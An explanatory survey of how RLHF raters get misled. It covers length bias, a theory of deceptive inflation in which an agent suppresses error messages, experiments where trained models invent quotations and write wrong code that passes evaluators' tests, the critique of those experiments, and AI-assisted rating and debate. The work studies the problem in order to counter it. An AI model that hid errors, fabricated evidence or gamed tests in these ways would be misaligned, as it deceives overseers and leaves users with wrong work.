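Developers can try to remove the influence of length and layout from the ratings. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ(length_A − length_B))

Fitting the model estimates γ, the effect of length, along with the scores. Leaving γ out afterwards gives scores that describe what raters would prefer if the answers were equally long. The model can also include terms for other features that a program can count, such as headings or bullet points.

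Another way to reduce length bias is to change the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on technical questions, where answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On dialogue, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On general questions, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Discarding data probably caused some of that fall, but the reward model still seems to have learned little from those ratings apart from length.

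Penalising long answers during reinforcement learning was less successful. In two of the three settings, the policy's reward did not improve, and on dialogue the judges preferred ordinary RLHF.

A reward model can be biased toward longer answers even if its training labels are balanced for length. In Wu's experiment, a reward model trained on random labels still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Controlling for length can also remove useful signal, since a longer answer may be better because it explains more.

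Confidence and agreement are much harder to control for than length. A program can count words and headings, but somebody has to judge how assertive an answer is or how much it agrees with the user, and the right amount of either depends on whether the answer is correct. Treating either as mere style would favour vague answers and needless objections.

Even a perfect control adds no information about which answer is right. In the earlier example of two medicines, most raters preferred the wrong answer because it was more polished. If polish was their only reason, removing its influence would leave an even split and a reward gap of zero. The policy would still give the wrong answer 10% of the time, as it did before training, instead of 98%. Reducing the rate below 10% would require raters who can tell which answer is correct, or another source of that information.

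## Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters

Raters who favour long or confident answers had those preferences before training. RLHF could do something worse by teaching a model new ways to make bad work look good, so that raters judge it less accurately after training than before. There is a mathematical argument that RLHF rewards this when raters see only part of what a model did. The best-known experiment with human raters reported this effect, but other researchers later found serious flaws in its training setup.

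### Raters who see only part of the work

Software agents do much of their work where raters can't see it. An agent that installs a program may run dozens of commands, while the rater sees only a log of messages and has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this situation, which they call partial observability, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees everything, while the rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief.

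For example, suppose half of installations succeed, and that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the log shows every error, the rater always knows what happened, so the average rating is 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent suppresses all error messages, and that a rater who sees none thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the installation worked. Every installation then gets a rating of 0.8. Hiding errors raises the average rating by 0.3, but the success rate stays the same.

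RLHF reinforces whatever raises the rating. Suppose hiding errors raises the expected rating by 0.3, the learned reward equals the expected rating, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of hiding errors by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. A policy that hid errors 1% of the time would end up hiding them about 17% of the time.

The gain depends on the rater being too trusting. A rater who knows that the agent hides its errors learns nothing from an empty log, so their belief falls to 0.5 and the agent no longer benefits from hiding them. Lang and colleagues show more generally that a rater who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly gives ratings that are correct on average, though they call this case unrealistic. Even such a rater would have to give every installation the same 0.5 rating, so the agent couldn't learn from the ratings to install software more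 reliably.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Write G for the true value of one attempt at a task, and G_obs for the value the rater expects after seeing the log. An attempt's overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and its underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true value J, its apparent value J_obs, and its average errors E⁺ (over) and E⁻ (under). These always satisfy

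J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

When the agent hides its errors in the example above, half the attempts are failures that the rater overestimates by 0.8, so E⁺ is 0.4. The other half are successes that the rater underestimates by 0.2, so E⁻ is 0.1. The policy therefore looks better than it is by E⁺ − E⁻, or 0.3.

The definitions compare a policy with the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
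- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but the work suffers.

With unlimited comparisons, and if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy has a lower J_obs, then RLHF's choice must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. RLHF's choice has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, it must then have a higher E⁺, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which meets the definition of overjustification.

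Their installation example shows both problems. The agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent loses another point if it hides a failure, because people would rather know. A rater who sees no message about CUDA can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

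| Situation | What the agent does | True average value | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; rater's suspicion is 50% | Installs it with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Installs it with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; rater's suspicion is 90% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| | Installs it with errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 |

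In the 50% case, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. RLHF stops favoring this only when the rater assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure whenever CUDA is missing from the log. But a very suspicious rater also penalizes an agent that sensibly stops after the drivers. In the 90% case, the agent attempts an installation that usually fails, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a log without CUDA. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true value by 3.5 points.

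In an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers behind the theory, compared these behaviours to the way a child might do chores. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch inflates the parents' opinion of the cleaning. A child who keeps carrying a broom past the television so that the parents notice is overjustifying. Emmons considers overjustification more a trade-off than a danger, since it comes from an incentive to keep people informed.

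He also stresses that neither definition requires intent. The agent doesn't need to plan to deceive the rater or have any idea what the rater believes. Trial and error is enough, because behaviour that happens to make the rater overrate it earns more reward.

Choosing the right level of suspicion is hard because the rater's beliefs affect what the agent learns. Filan points out that a rater who expects deception 80% of the time may end up with an agent that only overjustifies, while one who expects it 1% of the time may end up with an agent that deceives. In both cases, training makes the rater's belief wrong.

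Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what the rater can't see. If the training algorithm is given what the rater believes after seeing each log, it can infer what they value from their choices. The researchers tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed to choose the best policy. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case where the agent hides errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can't infer from the ratings which the rater would prefer. The correction also requires an exact account of the rater's beliefs, which developers don't have.

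The theory shows what RLHF rewards but not how often models learn it. It also covers raters who lack evidence, but many raters have the evidence and lack the time or knowledge to use it. Emmons says limited reasoning was part of the motivation for the paper, but the paper makes no precise claim about it. An experiment is needed to find out what happens when raters are hurried.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

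In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They were looking for unintended misleading behaviour, which they call "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). They contrast it with misleading behaviour that researchers produce on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or training it on malicious examples.

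The experiments used two tasks whose correct answers were already known. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long on average. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

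Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, using three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward, for questions:** a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The judgements came from an earlier study of debate, which set no time limit.
- **General reward, for questions:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of the Chatbot Arena website.
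- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward imitates a rater rather than being trained on a rater's judgments. In a pilot, evaluators checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

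For the final judgements, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program. They could read the passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

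An answer counted as accepted if the evaluator gave it more than a 50% chance of being right, and "not sure" counted as a rejection. The researchers measured the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that easier questions couldn't distort the comparison.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
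|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators accepted more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones.

These figures fit the equation from the theory. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, E⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. Assuming correctness didn't change, the task-specific results imply that E⁺ rose by 10.8 points and E⁻ by 4.8. The difference is the 6.0-point rise in acceptance, and the sum is the 15.6-point rise in errors. Evaluators therefore also became worse at recognising right answers. In programming, almost all of the change came from evaluators accepting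 more wrong programs.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the effect wasn't limited to a few people. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators didn't try less hard after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

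The question-answering evaluators were unreliable even before RLHF, when their error rate was only 7 to 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing. Reading 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, in three minutes requires a speed of 1,250 words a minute, so most could only have skimmed.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out what had persuaded them. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the quotations were real wouldn't expose the error.

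The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

After RLHF, wrong programs were better at passing the evaluators' tests. A wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before RLHF, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests. In one case, the RLHF-trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, yet it was easier to reject because its clear layout made the mistake visible. Wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on reading the code.

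The model could have produced all of these results without learning anything about its evaluators. Training on the programming task rewarded it for passing two easy tests, and a program that passes those will often pass other easy tests too. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test, but the simpler explanation accounts for most of their results.

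They also tried to detect wrong programs automatically with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the classifier did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A detector that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made more convincing.

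As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. In question answering, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The main result therefore depended on using a reward that could be high for wrong answers, not on reinforcement learning alone.

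### Two flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, that this reward was much worse than readers would assume. They had planned to extend the experiment and began by running its code on the question-answering task with the general reward. As in the original, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the policy had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

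Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the policy had never seen most of the passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for 86–88% of questions. A policy that guessed on these questions and answered all the others correctly would score only about 57%, so training could do little to raise accuracy.

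The reward models had even less information, because their input did not include the passage. They scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the model's answer. The policy therefore lost no reward for inventing a quotation, provided that it sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention this, which is slightly too strong. A table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand, especially in a paper that describes its methods as standard practice.

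They then fixed the setup by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the policy reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it fell from about 52% to 50%.

To separate the effect of the missing text from that of the newer model, they restored both flaws and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. But this run showed no reward hacking, which they define as learned reward rising while accuracy falls. That fits badly with their claim that the two flaws entirely explain the reward hacking in the original, because restoring the flaws should then have brought it back. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must matter too.

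Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the behaviour in dispute. Wen and colleagues claimed that people accepted more answers while accuracy barely changed, not that accuracy fell. A policy whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at 50% wouldn't meet the narrower definition, but it could mislead people just as much.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they measured whether the policy became more accurate but not whether people became worse at judging it. They also didn't retrain a policy with the task-specific reward, although they expect it to have the same problems. Each of their long-passage runs took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which limited what they could try.

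They didn't repeat the programming runs either, but they did inspect the data. The code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions short and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would also explain why the programs became harder to read. The limit alone wouldn't explain why wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' tests, but the reward for passing easy tests would.

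### Whether a judge without the source is a bug

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in another version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and that earlier research on scalable oversight had also used judges who couldn't read the passage. They also said that widely used training software commonly shortens the policy's input, even if the leading developers have the resources to avoid this. They still consider the sophistry unintended, but accept that people may reasonably disagree about what counts as intended.

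The defence of the reward model has some force. Lang and colleagues' theory applies directly to raters who can't see the source, and many real raters are close to that position. For example, a person judging a research report rarely opens every citation. The evaluators' error rates were only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that having three minutes with a long passage helps little more than having no passage.

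But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which this reward model couldn't do. Checking even a small share of quotations would make inventing them risky. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier research also had other information, so those studies don't support giving the reward model only the argument.

Their repaired version has the opposite problem, because its reward model received the entire passage for every answer and so saw much more of the evidence than a person who has time only to skim. The 72% shows that RLHF can teach a policy to answer correctly when the judge has the evidence. That is useful to know, though few people doubted it, and it doesn't show what happens when only the policy has the evidence.

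Shortening the passages is harder to defend. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the full passage from the policy, and the theory assumes that the policy sees everything. The worry about RLHF is that a model able to give the right answer will learn to give a convincing one instead. But on most questions, the original policy couldn't have known the right answer, so it could only improve its argument.

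Fixing both flaws together means that neither study tests the most relevant combination.

| | Reward model has no passage | Reward model has the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees about 480 tokens | Original experiment: accuracy about 50%, evaluators misled more often. With the newer model: accuracy near 50%, no human study | Not run |
| Policy sees the full passage | Not run | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, no human study |

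The bottom-left cell resembles a capable model with a poorly informed rater. The result would depend on whether true arguments tend to sound better than false ones. If they do, the policy could become more accurate even though the rater can't check anything. If they sound equally good, training would improve both kinds of argument without changing accuracy.

### What the human results still show

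Despite these flaws, the 35 evaluators, who had the passage in front of them, accepted 41–47% of certain wrong answers before training and 65–70% afterwards. Training had optimized the arguments to score well with a reward model that had no access to the passage, but they also persuaded people who could read it. This is good evidence that training against a poorly informed judge can produce text that misleads better-informed people who are short of time.

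The control run supports this reading if the researchers shortened its passages in the same way. In that case, a policy that couldn't see most of the passage still didn't become nearly as misleading when its reward depended on the right answer. That would make the reward model's lack of information the more important flaw. But the paper never mentions shortening passages in any run, so it's unclear whether the control had the same limit.

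The experiment can't support the broader claim that RLHF as developers normally practise it has this effect, or one of this size, because developers would usually try to give both models the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, as with the GPT-4o update. They doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong the effect is when paid raters give the feedback.

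These criticisms apply less to the programming result, because its reward did check the code and most problem descriptions fitted within the limit. The experiment also resembles a common situation, in which a developer rewards code for passing a few tests and a reviewer then runs a few more of the same kind. Nobody has yet repeated it with the limits removed.

The repaired experiment doesn't rule out that its policy became more misleading when it was wrong. Suppose evaluators' false positive rate had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wrong answers fell from 51% of all answers to 28%, so the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. Users would be better off, but raters would catch less than a third of the remaining mistakes, down from more than half. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, so a developer would have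 to measure the false positive rate again after training.

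## Giving human raters AI assistance

Raters who lack time or knowledge may judge better if an AI system does part of the work. The system can judge the items on which it is reliable and leave the rest to people, or help people with each item by finding sources or pointing out mistakes. Specialists checking research reports became much more accurate when they audited an AI agent's verdicts instead of working from scratch. Ordinary raters know less about the subject, so they are more likely to over-rely on an AI assistant, accepting its verdict when it is wrong.

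In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and three people trained in fact-checking voted on the correct label for each. The researchers recruited the raters online and didn't select them for fact-checking skill.

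The AI checker was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations from the results, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave an overall verdict.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs (leaving about 33), and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agree with the majority. If 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61. The checker's verdicts were more often correct when its confidence was higher, and routing depends on this relationship.

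The checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of five or six raters on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The researchers then combined the two, keeping the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the raters' majority vote otherwise.

This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%, to human raters. On those sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' judgments there therefore raises overall accuracy by (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

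That gain is statistically significant but probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. A later batch of ratings gave 90.3% with the same cut-off, so the result doesn't depend on one group of raters. Nobody has tried the cut-off on new sentences.

Routing can't fix mistakes that the checker makes confidently. The checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only 111 of these were among the 280 that people saw. No one reviewed the other 125, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

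### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues next gave raters different parts of the checker's output, with a separate group of about 70 people for each version. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from unaided raters wasn't statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
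|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
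| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Two outputs with opposed verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row but isn't itself published. A chart in the paper shows unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the split between right and wrong verdicts is consistent with 67.3%.

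Only the quotations improved raters' accuracy overall. They helped when the checker's verdict was right and did not measurably reduce accuracy when it was wrong, possibly because the checker had sometimes found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong.

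The opposed outputs caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Raters had twice as much text to read as in any other version and may have ignored it. The researchers hadn't trained the checker to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the tutorial told them it made mistakes and another warning appeared beside every output. Jain and colleagues' offer to double the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy didn't prevent this either. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with the offer and 61.4% without it, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when offered the extra pay.

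Over-reliance is especially harmful for RLHF because it leads raters to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't average out. If each rater is right 61.5% of the time, a majority of 41 independent raters is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 26% of the time, and adding more raters makes the label more likely to be wrong. These figures assume that all the sentences were equally hard, which they surely weren't. Even so, developers can't rely on a vote to correct a wrong verdict that they showed to the raters.

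The help didn't save time. Raters took longer per sentence with every version than they did unaided.

### Help for raters who have improved

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran another round in which every rater saw the search results and quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the accuracy of the combination from 89.3% to 91.3%. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were the confident mistakes that nobody had checked.

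Practice may account for much of that improvement. The 89.3% used ratings from the first round, while the 91.3% came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. A final round compared practised raters with and without help over the same period. By then, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The combination scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the help no longer made a measurable difference.

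Seeing the checker's full output, including its confidence, now made practised raters less accurate on the doubtful sentences. They were right 74.1% of the time unaided and 70.0% of the time with it.

A simple calculation shows why the same help can become harmful. Suppose a rater is right with probability h when working alone, and an assistant is right with probability a. The rater adopts the assistant's verdict with probability d when it is right and e when it is wrong, and otherwise answers as they would have alone. If the two make their mistakes independently, the help changes the rater's accuracy by

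a × d × (1 − h) − (1 − a) × e × h

The first term represents the rater's mistakes that the assistant corrects, and the second represents the rater's correct answers that it changes to wrong ones. A rater who can't tell the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones has d = e, and the expression becomes d × (a − h). Assistance then improves accuracy only if the assistant is more accurate than the rater. A less accurate assistant can still help, but only if the rater rejects enough of its wrong verdicts.

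For the version with quotations, reasoning and a verdict, a is 0.605, and the accuracy figures imply that d was about 0.51 and e about 0.27, so raters had some ability to spot bad verdicts. At those rates, the help raises accuracy by about 3 points for a rater who is 67% accurate alone, makes no difference for one who is 75% accurate, and lowers accuracy by about 4 points for one who is 85% accurate. The practised raters, at 74.1%, were almost exactly at the break-even point, and this version made no significant difference to them. The version with a confidence score did make them less accurate.

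A developer therefore has to measure d and e again whenever the raters or the assistant change. An assistant that does well in a test on novices could make experienced raters less accurate.

### Written critiques of summaries

An assistant can also point out possible flaws without giving an overall verdict. The rater still has to decide whether each criticism is right, but confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it.

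In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained a model on critiques that people had written, then asked raters to list the flaws in summaries of short texts. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave the model's summaries a lower average score (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

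Those figures could just mean that raters accepted bad criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and record the flaw. Raters found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had written the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms raters made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the help didn't make raters noticeably less careful.

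Valid criticisms rose, but so did invalid ones, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws in texts of under 3,000 words.

### Training a critic with inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applies the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. The researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF. Raters who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily judge a critique of it either, so the researchers had the raters insert the bugs themselves.

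1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code, looking for bugs that it misses in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks three critiques written by models, along with their own description, and marks which ones caught the bug.
4. The usual RLHF steps then train the critic on these rankings.

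Knowing about the bug made contractors agree more often on which critique was better. McAleese and colleagues also found that critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, though they used automatic evaluations instead of human ones for this comparison.

A critic can catch more bugs by making more comments, but it then also invents more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

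reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would produce the best RLHF data.

### What CriticGPT added to human review

The human reviewers used for comparison came from the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how short the human reviews were, and then to the contractors' unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries.

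The other test used bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally and an earlier rater had caught. Judges who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by unaided people 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques written by people with CriticGPT's help to those written by unaided people 60.4% of the time, so adding a person did not make CriticGPT's critiques more popular.

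In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people working with CriticGPT contributed mostly by removing false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These teams were more thorough than people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

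CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", and asked people to review the answers it criticised. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

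This doesn't mean that critiques made reviewers four times as observant, because CriticGPT selected the first group's answers, and those probably contained more mistakes. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms. A fair comparison would have a second group review the same answers without the critiques.

McAleese and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's choices directly in one experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions, so the problems were near the limit of its ability. Raters most need assistance with problems this hard, but the critic usually couldn't spot the bugs either.

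### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for working programmers, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It can read the whole project and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. This access let the newer reviewer catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to keep false alarms rare, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive value of

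P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth showing only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. Automatic checks during training are instead set to allow more false alarms so that they catch more errors.

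By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That suggests many comments were useful, but the figure isn't an accuracy rate. Programmers often made the changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they may have dismissed correct comments.

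In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and only found out after an hour's work that it was right. She also reported that people were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release.

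### Mistakes the assistant shares with the policy

An assistant helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. OpenAI's reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may well miss bugs that Codex missed. Trębacz also mentions the risk that the model learns to write code that avoids the reviewer's objections. To watch for this, the team compares how people respond to the reviewer's comments. Programmers edited the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written changes. The team considers these figures similar, but neither includes bugs that the reviewer missed.

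Jain and colleagues' checker was also a Gemini model judging Gemini's answers. Its web searches gave it information that the original model may not have had, which is probably a better safeguard than having the same model recheck its answers.

Training can make shared mistakes a larger fraction of the policy's mistakes even if the assistant doesn't change. Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes, and raters with an assistant can catch 80 of them. If training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20, 28 mistakes remain, and raters can catch 8 of them. The policy now makes far fewer mistakes, but raters can catch only 29% of them, down from 80%.

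Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which answers are wrong. Jain and colleagues could detect it only because trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence, and they expect such labels to become harder to get as models improve. Deliberately planted errors are a partial substitute, but a critic trained on them can specialise in the kinds of error that were planted. Before the researchers added the search for longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

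None of these studies trained one policy on assisted ratings and another on unaided ratings and compared them. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the policy, but warned that a critic might add its own consistent biases to the labels.

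## Debate between models before a weaker judge

Raters often accept an AI assistant's mistakes, and a second model might help by exposing them. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker model that couldn't reliably answer the question alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

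### How a debate works

The basic version has four steps:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

One model usually plays both sides. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer. They can also train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates.

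In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two models where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both models always make their best available point, the judge can tell from this one line of argument which answer is better, without seeing a full comparison of the two places.

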